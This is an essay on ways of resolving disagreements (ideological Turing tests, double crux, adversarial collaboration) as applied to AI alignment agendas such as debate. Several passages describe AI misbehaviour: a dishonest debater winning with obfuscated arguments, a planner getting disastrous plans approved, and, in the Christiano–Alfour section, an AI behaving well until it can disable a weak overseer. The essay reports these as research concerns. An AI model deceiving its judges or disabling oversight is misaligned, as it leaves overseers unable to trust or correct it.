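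Brand and colleagues leave open whether these pass rates are surprisingly high or surprisingly low. That depends partly on how often genuine reasons reach the same threshold. If real vegans' reasons got a 6 from other vegans only three times in four, a pass rate of 71% would nearly match theirs.

After allowing for differences between individual writers, raters and reasons, the researchers found no evidence that either side of any dispute was better at passing, apart from the misleading result for veganism on the absolute criterion. This counts against Caplan's inference, because Leavers and Remainers could explain each other's views about equally well and still disagreed, so nobody could tell from the test which side was right. The finding also counts against a suggestion by one of Caplan's readers that minorities have an advantage because they are surrounded by the majority's views.

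The researchers also predicted that people who often read about a subject, or often discuss it with those who disagree, would be more likely to pass, but found no support for either prediction. On vaccines, the people who discussed the subject most were, if anything, slightly less likely to pass. On veganism, both habits were associated with lower pass rates on the absolute criterion, perhaps because vegans read and talk about veganism more than others and were also judged by the lukewarm raters. People reported their own habits, and the questions did not distinguish careful conversations from quarrels. Even so, a critic's long involvement in arguments about an agenda is weak evidence that the critic understands it.

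### Passing as a Democrat or a Republican

Adam Mastroianni, with Jason Dana and Kris Nichols, ran a test closer to Caplan's, which measured whether writers could fool readers rather than whether readers agreed with a reason. They published it in Experimental History as *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*. In 2019 they asked 902 American Democrats and Republicans to write at least 100 words beginning "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned the openings at random, so about half of the writers had to pretend, and they paid a bonus to writers who convinced most of their readers. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and earned more for picking out the fakes.

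Democratic and Republican readers did no better than chance at telling real members of their own party from fake ones, and they were no better at judging their own party than the other. Strong partisans wrote and judged as well as moderates. Readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and writers could not predict how convincing their own statements would be.

Mastroianni concludes that each side seems to understand the other "about as well as they understand themselves". But the readers also failed to tell their own side's genuine statements from fakes, mainly because they believed nearly all of them, and an imitator can pass such a test without much skill. The real and fake statements did differ. A statistical model sorted them correctly about 70% of the time, and a later version using the language model BERT did better. GPT-4, tested in May 2024, accepted statements as genuine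 even more readily than people did, so a critic should check how readily a language model accepts fakes before letting it stand in for a proponent.

A reader of the study objected that anyone can write "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph is not much harder. In Caplan's version, the judges could ask questions for an hour. Mastroianni agrees that longer statements or live questioning might expose more fakes, but adds that questioning might also make genuine members look suspicious. The subject also matters. He mentions a study by Mike Yeomans, *The Straw Man Effect*, in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obama's health care law. Almost every American hears every day what Democrats and Republicans believe, but far fewer could explain a health insurance law, and an alignment agenda is even more obscure.

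### Who could mark a test on an alignment agenda?

Suppose a critic of debate wants to show that she understands the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Under the rules of the British study, she would give three reasons for working on debate, and she might write these:

- People will not be able to check the work of systems more capable than they are.
- Two systems that look for each other's mistakes will find more of them than a person could alone.
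- The method should improve as the systems do.

Debate researchers would probably agree with all three reasons. But she could have written them after reading a single blog post, without knowing that the argument requires training to come close to an equilibrium, or that it covers only settings where a few errors do little harm. Listing three short reasons is enough to show that someone knows why people are vegan, but it gives almost no evidence of whether someone can follow an argument in which each step depends on the last.

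Questioning the critic would reveal more. When Tom Reed restated the weakness of debate to Irving in their interview, his version was close enough that many proponents might have accepted it in a survey, and the error came out only because Reed asked whether he had it right. A tester could put new cases to the critic and to the proponents separately, then compare their answers. One question could be whether the safety case would cover an AI agent that operates a power station. It would not, because one bad action there could be a disaster. Another could be whether more training would help if training had reached the equilibrium but a dishonest debater could still win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. It would not, because the claim that failed is about what happens at equilibrium. A critic who knew only the slogans would probably get at least one of these wrong, and the mistake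 would show both sides which part of the argument she had missed.

The harder problem is finding judges. In the British study, ten people from each side rated every reason, whereas the debate safety case has four authors. One of them would have to write the genuine statement and could not then judge it, which leaves three. If each had to pick the genuine statement out of a pair, all three would guess correctly one time in eight. Three correct answers would therefore be weak evidence that the critic had failed, and a split vote would be weak evidence either way. The tester could show them more pairs, but after a few rounds they would be judging the critic's writing style instead of the critic's understanding.

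People in a small field often know how their colleagues write. Someone who helped write the safety case may recognise a colleague's favourite phrase, or realise that only an insider would have mentioned an unpublished failed experiment. One person who tried the online version of Mastroianni's test recognised a genuine statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local anecdote. In alignment research, such details would give an advantage to critics with friends at the right institute. An editor could rewrite all the statements in the same plain style, much as Brand's team rewrote reasons in the first person, but an editor who knows the subject might quietly correct the critic's mistakes.

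For these reasons it makes more sense for the critic to sign the summary and for the proponents to mark each sentence as right, wrong or missing something. This loses the main advantage of Caplan's version, that judges who don't know the author can't mark a critic down out of dislike, but it gives the critic a list of corrections instead of a vote. The proponents should also mark a summary by one of their own, ideally without knowing who wrote it, because the hawks in 1972 rejected more than a quarter of what other hawks had written. If debate researchers object to a fifth of the sentences in a colleague's account, a critic whose account draws objections at the same rate has done well.

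Ideological Turing tests are rare in AI alignment research. LessWrong's *Ideological Turing Tests*, a list of posts on the subject, includes one on vegetarianism from 2015, a playtest from 2018 and an attempt from 2025 at passing as a supporter of effective altruism. The entry closest to a test on an alignment agenda is Alexandre Variengien's 2024 guess at the vision of Conjecture, an AI safety company.

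### The complete and honest version

*On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)*, a LessWrong post, proposes a stricter test for people who think Caplan's is too easy. It adds four conditions. The imitator must not use rhetorical tricks, such as leaving out relevant information, and must not make the other side look irrational. They must keep this up through very long debates with expert observers who ask close questions, and they must be able to answer every argument they would themselves use against the view.

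The post claims that nobody can pass this test while holding a decisive argument against the view. The fourth condition would require you to answer that argument, and you could not do so without making the other side look irrational. You may still disagree because you start from different assumptions, but you would also have to answer any decisive argument for preferring yours. So anyone who passes must accept that the other side is rational from some perspective.

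A reader of the post concedes that this seems to follow from the definition, but objects that the test no longer measures understanding. Suppose the critic knows a fact that would lead the holders of a view to abandon it. The critic then fails because the holders don't know that fact, however well the critic understands them. The critic also fails if the holders have heard the argument and have no good answer. The reader suspects that the post promotes a worldview in which nobody is ever plainly wrong.

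A complexity theorist who had found a mistake in the proof behind a debate protocol would fail for the same reason. She could not defend the protocol under close questioning, even if she understood it better than its inventors did.

The test is less severe on an agenda whose proponents admit what they don't know. Between 2020 and 2025, a critic posing as a supporter of debate could have answered questions about obfuscated arguments by saying that the problem was unsolved but worth working on. Supporters believed roughly that, and it does not make them look irrational. The same critic might have had a decisive argument against anyone who said that debate was ready to use. Preparing for the test would at least have made the critic notice which of these two claims the objection refutes.

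Long questioning by experts is worth keeping on its own, because it tests whether the critic can apply the argument to cases the summary didn't mention. Requiring the critic to answer every objection tests the agenda as much as the critic, because the proponents may have no answer either. A tester who wants to measure understanding should let the critic reply, in the proponents' voice, "we have no answer to that", and then ask the proponents whether they have one.

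### What restating a view does to the two sides

Many people recommend the ideological Turing test because they think opponents who feel understood are more willing to listen, which was also Rapoport's reason for his procedure. But a critic can come to understand a view better without liking its holders more, or like them more without agreeing with them more, so evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

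In the 1960s, psychologists at Columbia University studied role reversal, a procedure related to Rapoport's in which people in a dispute present the opponent's position as if it were their own. *Techniques of Inducing Cooperation Between Adversaries* (Deutsch, 1966) describes an experiment in which David W. Johnson used it with competing groups to find out which conditions influence how well it reduces conflict. *The effects of role-reversal during the discussion of opposing viewpoints* (Muney and Deutsch, 1968) applied it to discussions between people who disagreed. *Role Reversal in Psychodrama* (Kellerman) cites both among research on attitude change, and notes that researchers had still not tested most of an earlier paper's 26 hypotheses about role reversal.

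Those experimenters were mainly interested in conflict and attitudes, and a result they counted as a success could be a failure in criticism. Arguing the other side's case can make a negotiator more flexible, which makes a deal more likely. But a reviewer who becomes more flexible after arguing for a safety case may have stopped looking for flaws. A reviewer needs the exercise to produce a more accurate understanding of the case, and a change of attitude is welcome only if that understanding justifies it.

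Studies fairly consistently link understanding with less hostility, though much of the evidence is only correlational. In the British study, which asked about hostility for Brexit and veganism but not for vaccines, people who passed the test were less likely to call their opponents ignorant or immoral. The difference was tiny on Brexit, where 38% of those who failed and 41% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant. On veganism, the size of the difference depended on the criterion. Under the absolute criterion, 44% of those who failed and 70% of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, but most of that gap again came from the lukewarm non-vegans. Under the relative criterion, the figures were 56% and 58%.

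Brand and colleagues point out that causation could run either way. People who think well of their opponents may try harder to find good reasons for their views, or finding good reasons may lead people to think better of their opponents. Experiments give some support to the second explanation. In 2020, Stanley and colleagues found that people who were shown the other side's reasons formed a less negative impression of those who held them. Experimental History cites similar research on American voters, who liked the other party more and considered it less obstructive after learning what its members were really like. But people in those experiments were given accurate information about their opponents and did not have to restate anything, so a well-written report might increase goodwill as much as an ideological Turing test, with far less effort from the critic.

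Restating a view might also make a critic agree with it. In several experiments from the 1960s, people who argued for a disputed position came to accept it more readily than people who only heard the arguments, though not every experiment found this. One explanation was that arguing for a position gets people to weigh opposing information fairly, perhaps for the first time.

More recent work suggests that the effect depends on whose reasons people give. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone's Mind* describes an experiment on universal health care in which participants were told, falsely, that they would debate a 22-year-old man from Ohio with opposite political views. Some participants only thought of reasons why someone might take the opposite position on health care, while others also had to take the man's perspective. An Institute for Public Relations summary of research on this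 question reports that taking an opponent's perspective makes people less likely to persuade themselves. People who look for opposing arguments on their own choose ones that fit their values, but trying to think like someone with different values leads them to arguments they find hard to accept.

This is nearly the difference between a steelman and an ideological Turing test. A critic who builds the best case for debate will use considerations she already finds important, and may persuade herself. The Roman who decided that unemployment benefits would please Annona did this, with a reason only a Roman would find convincing. A critic who tries to reproduce Irving's reasons will include some that don't convince her. If the health care result also holds for technical subjects, which nobody has shown, steelmanning would change more critics' minds, while the ideological Turing test would help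 them better understand what proponents think.

To test whether restating an agenda improves the discussion, researchers would therefore have to measure several things before and after. The proponents could mark the critic's summary for accuracy. Both sides could rate each other's competence and honesty, and estimate the agenda's probability of success. A comparison group should read the proponents' own summary for the same length of time without writing one. Forecasters in a later project on AI risk did summarise each other's views and record their probabilities, but as part of a much longer programme of discussion, so it is difficult to tell what effect the summaries had by themselves.

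## How does a double crux session work, and does it resolve disagreements?

Double crux is a method for finding the claims that a disagreement depends on. It is useful because a critic can state an agenda accurately and still spend an hour arguing about a part of it that matters to neither side. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, was teaching it by 2015. A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the main question. A double crux is a claim that is a crux for both sides.

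*Double Crux*, a chapter of the CFAR handbook by Duncan Sabien, starts with two people who argue only about conclusions. Alice wants more money for space exploration, Bob calls it a decadent waste, and the argument stalls. Sabien would have them ask what they would need to know about the world to answer the question. People who are trying to win have a reason to avoid this, because it shows an opponent which beliefs to challenge. They may even hide their real reason among eleven others. But each person knows their own beliefs far better than the other does, so if both want the truth, they save time by telling each other which beliefs to challenge.

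That takes trust, which Sabien defends by analogy with drawing marbles from a bag in which 70% are black. Someone who always guesses black will be right 70% of the time, while someone who mixes in 30% white guesses to match the bag will be right only 58% of the time. Sabien argues that, likewise, people make the fewest mistakes about others if they assume good faith until they have clear evidence against it. The analogy works if wrongly trusting someone does as much harm as wrongly distrusting them. A researcher who admits a weak point to someone hunting for a damaging quotation may lose more than they would gain from several honest conversations.

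### The five steps

Sabien's version of the method has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete. The pair define their terms and pick a test case, preferably about an action. Instead of asking whether you should be more outgoing, they ask whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes and they compare lists, or they search together by saying aloud what it would take to change their minds.
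4. "Resonate" with the candidate. Each person imagines that the shared crux is true, then that it is false, and notices any reluctance to draw the conclusion that is supposed to follow.
5. Repeat, with the crux as the new disagreement, until they reach something they can check.

Suppose a critic and a researcher disagree about whether debate is a promising way to make AI systems safe. "Promising" is vague, so they ask instead whether a particular company should put five more people on it next year. The researcher lists two cruxes, that training can bring the debaters close to an equilibrium and that human judges are reliable enough. The critic doubts only the first, so they have a shared crux. The critic then imagines reading a paper showing that training did bring the debaters close to an equilibrium. She finds that she would still hesitate, because a dishonest debater might win with an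 obfuscated argument. She had not listed that reason, so they look for a shared crux again.

Some disagreements disappear at the second step. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he discovered that they meant by it anything from a 20% to an 80% probability.

In Sabien's account, a session succeeds when both people accept the same if-then statements. Two people who disagree about school uniforms might agree that schools should have them if they prevent bullying and should not if they don't. A session can therefore succeed without changing either person's opinion of uniforms. The two still have to find out whether uniforms prevent bullying, and conversation may be a poor way to do that. One reader of the chapter said a session with several practitioners was like people who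 know no medicine arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. In this reader's view, they searched one another's beliefs for a testable claim when they should have opened a textbook.

### What settling a crux does to the main question

Probabilities make it easier to see when a shared crux will end a dispute. Let B be the main claim, say that debate would keep an AI research agent's errors rare enough, and let C be the crux, that training can bring the debaters close to equilibrium. A person's confidence in B should then be

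P(B) = P(B|C)P(C) + P(B|not C)(1 − P(C)),

where P(B|C) is how likely they would think B if they knew that C was true. The table gives numbers for a researcher and for two different critics.

| | Probability of C | B if C is true | B if C is false | Probability of B now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| First critic | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| Second critic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

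The researcher and the first critic differ only about C, so an experiment that shows whether C is true would end their dispute. Both would move to 0.8 if C is true and to 0.1 if it is false.

The same experiment may settle very little with the second critic. If C is false, both again end at 0.1. If C is true, the researcher moves to 0.8 but the critic only to 0.3, because she has some further reason to doubt debate and C was never really her crux. The gap between them then shrinks only from 0.61 to 0.5, after what may have been a year's work.

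Before the experiment, the two critics look almost the same, at 0.17 and 0.12. The researcher can tell them apart only by asking what they would think if C were true, which is roughly what the fourth step does without numbers. Writing down the answers before anyone collects evidence would also make it harder for either side to come up with a new reason afterwards. Forecasters in a later project on AI risk scored cruxes by how much each one would change beliefs.

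### How often do two people share a crux?

Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health, published a long criticism of double crux on LessWrong in October 2017. His main objection was that shared cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ, because most beliefs about them rest on many moderately important considerations. For example, Lewis doubts that God exists and would still doubt it if someone refuted the argument from evil. A believer who came to accept that argument might keep believing for other reasons. Two people will share a crux far less often than one person will have one. If one person in five had a crux on some topic, and cruxes were independent, both people would have one in only one pair out of 25, and the two cruxes would still have to match.

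A question can also be more of a crux for one person than for the other. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman, another researcher, about whether MIRI was doing good research. Lewis expected that losing would substantially change his mind. He saw no reason to expect the same of Shulman, who might lose and still think well of MIRI because of other evidence. Shulman would then be like the second critic in the table.

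Lewis proposed a way to check whether people who say they have found a crux really have one. In the strict sense, a belief B depends entirely on its crux C, so P(B|not C) is zero and nobody should be more confident of B than of C. He imagines someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad, is 60% sure that it would cause a recession, and calls the recession a crux. Even if a recession would make the tax certainly bad, this person must think it at least 75% likely to be bad without one, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. The recession is a reason for the belief, but ruling it out would barely change the belief. Lewis offered odds of 5 to 1 that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break this rule. When he had suggested a similar test earlier, a CFAR staff member replied that they couldn't run it then and might not disagree with his prediction.

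CFAR's instructors gave several answers. Eli Tyre, who had done the most work on the method that year, said that many reasons often depend on a single unstated assumption. He has plenty of evidence that things fall at about 9.8 metres per second squared, but all of it would become irrelevant if he learned that he was on the moon. In another example, which he based on a real conversation, someone accepts every argument about the damage from global warming but still sees no point in cutting emissions because, it turns out, they think only geoengineering can now help. Both sides accept the same evidence but disagree about which of it is relevant.

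Sabien answered that most people have one reason that far outweighs the others, and collect the rest afterwards because a long list sounds better. People from the same culture also tend to argue over the same reasons, so their cruxes overlap more than they would by chance. Sabien considered double crux very valuable if pairs could find a shared crux in 40 to 70% of disagreements, and probably not worth pursuing if they could do so in only 10 to 25%.

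Another staff member said that a typical belief has many cruxes. Lewis took this as a sign that CFAR had no settled idea of what a crux was. The number of cruxes affects what people should do, since a pair who expect only one can stop when they find it. It also affects how confident they should be. If a belief depends on three independent claims, someone who is 80% sure of each can be at most about 51% sure of the belief.

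Some arguments about alignment have clear cruxes. The debate safety case by Buhl and colleagues needs all four of its claims, so each is a crux for someone who accepts the case as a whole, and a critic only needs to find the one she doubts most. The broader question of whether advanced AI will turn out well is more like Lewis's question about God. People support their answers with guesses about technology, companies and governments, and could give up several of them without changing their minds.

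### Looking for the strongest consideration instead

Matthew Graves, who also defended the method, said it still works when nobody has a strict crux. A person with twelve reasons for ordering pizza can identify the one that would change the odds most if it turned out to be false, and start there. Lewis thought this was sensible but wasn't double crux, and he saw no need for more jargon when English already had "strong consideration".

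He preferred the way some very good philosophers argue. Each person gives the considerations that move them most. They rank these by how much each one affects the conclusion and how open they are to changing their minds about it, then discuss them in order, moving on when another topic looks more useful. A utilitarian and a Kantian who disagree about euthanasia may know that their moral theories are a perfect double crux, but they don't debate the theories because neither is likely to convert the other in an afternoon. Philosophers who argue this way also stop when one of them would learn more from reading a book.

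Sabien thought this procedure overlapped with double crux by about 85%, while Lewis put it at 25%. The estimates differed partly because Sabien included the habits that CFAR teaches along with the method, such as curiosity and a willingness to be wrong. Lewis suspected that those habits accounted for all of the benefit. Sabien replied that telling people to be curious has little effect, but giving them a crux to look for somehow makes them behave that way. The aim was to give at least a third of beginners 5 to 25% of a good philosopher's skill after an hour or two of teaching.

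Lewis's more serious worry was that the method could make people's beliefs worse. Sabien had conceded that careful reasoners would find fewer cruxes. If so, Lewis argued, someone who finds one should be alarmed and ask experts whether the question really depends on it. Two people who wrongly agree that B depends entirely on C will investigate C, reach the same answer about B and feel surer than before. They have both used the same wrong value for P(B|C) in the formula, and no evidence about C will correct it. One of LessWrong's developers, who shared some of Lewis's doubts, had noticed, however, that people whose views had sounded monolithic began to describe many connected reasons once they started looking for cruxes.

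### The evidence from workshops

CFAR had taught double crux to several hundred people at workshops by 2017, and to more than a thousand including short courses. After a class in which pairs practised for about 20 minutes on a disagreement of their own, 124 participants filled in a short form for CFAR. Of these, 49% said they had found a double crux, a rate in the range that Sabien considered very valuable. Participants rated the conversation 7.8 out of 10 on average, with an average of 8.1 among those who had found a double crux and 7.6 among the others.

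Participants who had easily found something to disagree about rated the conversation 8.1, against 7.1 for those who had not, which is a larger difference than that half point. A good topic may have mattered more than a crux. The form also had no question about whether anyone had changed their mind. Participants decided for themselves what counted as a double crux, and the ones they reported might not have qualified under Lewis's rule.

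Lewis objected to this kind of evidence because CFAR's staff had invented the method and stood to gain from good results, while participants had often paid a lot to attend and had enjoyed the company. He wrote that practitioners of alternative medicine can point to far more satisfied customers, and that CFAR's own lessons about bias should have made its instructors discount what they had seen. Sabien found it distressing that critics ignored hundreds of cases, but agreed that self-deception and pressure to conform were reasonable hypotheses to investigate. Tyre reported that double crux had completely resolved some disagreements, mostly between members of CFAR's staff. He wasn't convinced that it was the best method available, and more often used one that didn't require the other person to know any technique.

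In a rough comparison at one CFAR workshop, Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the group, while Sabien discussed with the other half how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. This is better evidence than the forms, but CFAR staff ran both classes, judged the results and published no scores. Sabien also pointed out that only the double crux half had learned to turn a dispute into specific predictions. That habit might explain the whole difference, and people can learn it without learning double crux.

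Outside the workshops, the method spread slowly. Raemon, a LessWrong writer, asked why in *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")* (2017), and noted that people at local meetups often agreed too much to practise, or differed over moral intuitions that evidence could not change. Raemon also listed dozens of skills that both people need, from noticing their own anger to letting the other person change their mind without embarrassment. One reader twice tried to use double crux on a practical question and both times ended up discussing how to add up different people's welfare, although everyone involved was a utilitarian. Another thought that reaching a philosophical question was a success, since the pair could stop arguing about things that would never have changed their minds. Several readers asked for a full public example of a session that had worked.

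There seems to be no published controlled test of double crux, and the handbook chapter itself says that the method "has yet to receive formal study". *Testing the Efficacy of Disagreement Resolution Techniques*, a LessWrong post from before the 2020 American election, gives a detailed plan for such a test. It proposes to recruit strangers online, ask them for probabilities on the answers to multiple-choice questions, and pair those who disagree most. One group of pairs would get no advice, another would get general advice about cooperating and asking questions, and a third would take a short course in double crux. After talking for at least half an hour, everyone would give new probabilities and earn more money for accurate ones.

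The plan measures accuracy and convergence separately, which would show whether Lewis was right that partners can converge on a mistake. Accuracy is measured in bits. A participant who raises their probability for the right answer from one in three to one in two has doubled the odds, from 1:2 to 1:1, and so gained one bit. Convergence is counted whether or not the partners move towards the truth. Experienced users would also rate how closely the conversations resembled double crux, to help tell whether a poor result was due to the method or the course.

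The planned pilot, with at least 30 people in each group, could have detected only a large effect. The estimate of how much participants' gains would vary came from data Beth Barnes supplied from OpenAI's debate experiments, where the standard deviations were between about one and two bits. With a standard deviation of two bits, double crux would have to beat the general advice by roughly one bit, doubling the average participant's odds on the right answer, to pass the usual significance test. Partners also influence each other, so 30 people in 15 pairs provide less information than 30 separate people would.

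### Christiano and Alfour look for a crux

The readers who wanted a full public example could find something close to one in 2023. *2022 Conjecture AI Discussions* (Miotti, 2023) introduces a project by Conjecture to bring out disagreements among people in the field and identify their cruxes. On 11 December 2022, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture discussed a central question in the field, the difficulty of alignment. Neither called it a double crux session, but they were looking for cruxes throughout.

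The participants agreed on topics by email, then wrote to each other for about two hours in a private Slack channel, with a separate thread for each point. Andrea Miotti moderated lightly. Conjecture explains that participants in the project could edit the transcript before it was published, or veto publication.

Alfour was pessimistic because he expected companies to race, thought alignment was hard in ways that people handle badly, and saw little time to improve. Christiano asked what this meant in figures. The transcript that Conjecture published contains these estimates:

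| Question | Christiano | Alfour |
|---|---|---|
| What share of investment will go to alignment? | 5–50%, depending on how severe the risks look | 1–5% |
| How long will concern about risk delay AI development? | 3–6 months if the risks look significant but subtle; 1–2 years in a typical bad scenario | Agreed |
| If deceptive alignment becomes a problem, can researchers study it in the laboratory first? | More than 50% likely | No figure; doubted that laboratory results would carry over |

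The two participants' numbers differed most on investment, but this difference turned out not to be a crux. Alfour thought that funders could not tell useful alignment work from useless work, so even a large budget would not reassure him. They dropped the subject within minutes, as the method recommends. Two people not using the method might have argued about budgets for much longer.

They spent much longer on whether AI systems can help people supervise other AI systems. In Christiano's simple version, one part of a model proposes plans and another part helps humans judge them. Alfour imagined that the judges can assess plans up to a day ahead, but the planner then learns to plan years ahead. In his scenario, the planner proposes a plan with disastrous long-term effects and the judges approve it. Christiano asked how the planner could acquire this ability without the supervisor acquiring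 it too. Alfour suggested that it might search the internet and try things until one worked. Christiano replied that the supervisor would see the results of the same experiments.

This exchange took a long time, partly because Alfour had pictured the supervisor as a separate addition to a finished planner, whereas Christiano meant to train the same internal machinery for both jobs. Once they had cleared that up, Alfour could explain his main worry, which was that the planner would gradually become part of a larger system that included its tools, its notes and other systems. The aims of that larger system could drift, much as human aims changed with writing, states and markets. Christiano answered that anyone who had worried about writing before its invention could have trusted later people to deal with it, since they would have had a long time. He argued that AI would speed up both the drift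 and the work of correcting it, so Alfour needed a reason to think that the drift would outpace the correction.

With half an hour left, Alfour said this felt like a crux. Christiano later restated it as the claim that even if developers align machine-learning systems in the narrow sense he had in mind, the systems will become part of a larger, smarter system that isn't aligned. The restatement added that few of his technical tools would help with that. Alfour marked it with a tick. Christiano broadly agreed that the usual techniques, such as training on human feedback and inspecting a model's internals, did not address this risk.

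It was clearly a crux for Alfour. It was less clearly one for Christiano, because he never said how much more dangerous AI would seem to him if Alfour were right, and he expected future AI systems to do most of the work on that problem. They had identified C but gave none of the numbers in the formula, including the probability of C, and neither suggested an observation that would test it.

Both thought the remaining 20 minutes were too short for it, so they turned to how companies would react to evidence of danger. Christiano described an experiment in which an AI system behaves well until it is clever enough to disable a weak overseer, and makes no failed attempts before then. He thought the leading companies would slow down if they saw this and also had evidence that a real system might be capable of a takeover. Alfour expected people to say that a laboratory result didn't count. They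 did not settle this either, but later events could at least show who was right.

At the end, Alfour asked what to do about the points they had left open. Christiano preferred to leave them, since many depended on the main crux. Neither reported changing an estimate. But Christiano had said at the start that he didn't really know why Alfour was pessimistic, and two hours later he could state the reason in a sentence that Alfour accepted.

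Conjecture invited people from seven organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and some independent researchers. Most were keen, but many later said their employers would not approve. One OpenAI researcher took part, and OpenAI then strongly recommended against publication. When the project paused, Conjecture had two discussions ready to publish, one with Christiano and one with John Wentworth, and a third was waiting for DeepMind's approval. Conjecture wrote that participants had found the discussions valuable and that organising them had taken a lot of time.

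## What have adversarial collaborations achieved in other sciences?

Christiano and Alfour found a crux in two hours, but neither proposed an observation that would test it. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design such a test, run it and publish the result together. Psychologists have done this since the 1980s. Neuroscientists later used the method to test whole theories of consciousness against each other, which is the closest parallel to testing rival alignment agendas.

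The psychologist Daniel Kahneman did more than anyone to promote the method. He wanted it to replace the usual academic exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, and he had modest hopes of what argument alone could do: "People don't change their minds," said Kahneman, in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. An entry on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, *Adversarial Collaboration Dispute Protocol*, summarises the procedure that he and his colleagues recommended. With some details that Kahneman gave to Big Think, it runs roughly as follows:

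1. The two sides establish what they agree on and where exactly they differ.
2. With a neutral arbiter to settle disputes, they design an experiment that should distinguish between their hypotheses.
3. Before the experiment, each side states what it expects and which results would change its mind.
4. They run the experiment, or the arbiter runs it for them. If the result is inconclusive, either side may propose a follow-up.
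5. All three publish one paper. The arbiter is responsible for some sections, and each side adds its own interpretation.

Kahneman called the last arrangement writing "in two voices". It lets people commit to a test without promising to agree on what the result means. Christiano and Alfour skipped the third step for their main crux.

### A dispute that came down to instructions

The earliest published example in psychology was about goals at work. In Gary Latham's experiments, people performed about as well with assigned goals as with goals they had helped to set. Miriam Erez's experiments had found that helping to set a goal made people more committed to it and improved their performance. Edwin Locke, a colleague, agreed to mediate.

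*It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, describes how Latham and Erez went through each other's studies with Locke present and listed every difference that might explain the results. Latham's tasks seemed more important to the people doing them. Erez's participants discussed their goals in groups of five or six, and half of them had set their own goal before they received another. Erez worked in Israel, which the researchers considered more collectivist than the United States and Canada, where Latham worked.

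Latham and Erez also compared what they told participants, which their published papers had not fully described. Latham's experimenters thanked people for coming and described the goal as "difficult but attainable". Erez's experimenters told people what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

Latham, Erez and Locke then ran four experiments at two American universities and published them in 1988. The earlier results had conflicted mainly because the instructions differed. Assigned goals worked as well as jointly set ones when the experimenter tried to persuade people to accept them, as Latham had done, instead of just announcing them. Four other factors contributed, including how hard the goal was, but according to SIOP these affected people's commitment and not their performance. Culture and group discussion had little or no effect. The paper reported mistakes the experimenters had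 made and ended with a separate comment from each author, since they still disagreed on some points.

This case suited adversarial collaboration because two laboratories had measured the same thing and got different answers. Something in their procedures had to differ, and the people who knew those procedures took part. Some disputes about debate are similar. Experiments with weak AI judges have found both gains and losses in accuracy, and the teams could start by comparing their instructions to judges on handling objections. But when the dispute is about whether debate will work on systems that nobody has built, the two sides have no conflicting results to compare.

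### Agreeing on the data and not on what it means

Kahneman's own collaboration was with Ralph Hertwig. They disagreed about the conjunction fallacy. People commit it when, for example, they read about a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is a mistake because everyone who is both is also a bank teller. Kahneman thought people make it because the woman sounds like a feminist. Hertwig suspected that many of them were reading "and" differently from the experimenters. In "members and guests are welcome", for example, "and" covers anyone who is either. He also argued that the mistake would disappear if people estimated how many women in a group fit each description, instead of how likely one woman is to fit it.

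Hertwig proposed two clearer wordings, "and are" and "who are". Kahneman agreed with his prediction for "who are" but not for "and are". Barbara Mellers arbitrated. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) reported in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* that asking for numbers of people did not by itself remove the mistake with any wording. But the mistake did disappear with Hertwig's wordings when they removed the unrelated filler items from the questionnaire. Hertwig and Kahneman could each find support in these results, and they published different interpretations.

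Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, using a preregistered plan, one recorded before they collected data. Their results went against Hertwig's account. The joint paper had not settled the question, but it gave outsiders a test that both sides had once accepted. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman had also believed that their method was new until Locke told them about the 1988 study, and they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

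A larger recent project ended in much the same way. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, the two are about equally rigid, or people at both extremes are more rigid than moderates. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right*, brought together supporters of all three positions. They first listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, then each rated every measure for quality and political bias. The only measure to survive was how far people change a belief when they see evidence.

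The team tested 52 political statements on about 2,000 people to find pairs that favoured left and right equally. In the main studies, participants rated how accurate a statement was from 0 to 100, read evidence for it, and rated it again. A moderator with no published stake in the dispute analysed the data. Across 6,181 people, those one standard deviation more conservative moved at most about one point less towards the evidence, depending on how the team measured conservatism. Those one standard deviation more politically extreme moved 1.0 to 1.5 points less.

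Everyone on the team accepted these numbers. They also accepted that some colleagues would read them as evidence that conservatives are more rigid, because the effect was consistent, and others as evidence of symmetry, because it was so small. The team had deliberately not agreed beforehand on how big a difference would matter. That probably made the collaboration easier to start, but it left the main disagreement unresolved. A test of an alignment agenda is more likely to change minds if the participants first agree on such a threshold, for instance how much more accurate a judge must become before debate counts as useful.

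Agreeing unanimously on one measure also limited what the project could show. Bowes and colleagues point out that their result holds for changing beliefs in response to evidence and may not hold for the measures they rejected. A researcher whose evidence came from one of the other 43 measures could fairly say that the project hadn't tested that measure.

### What the participants thought of it

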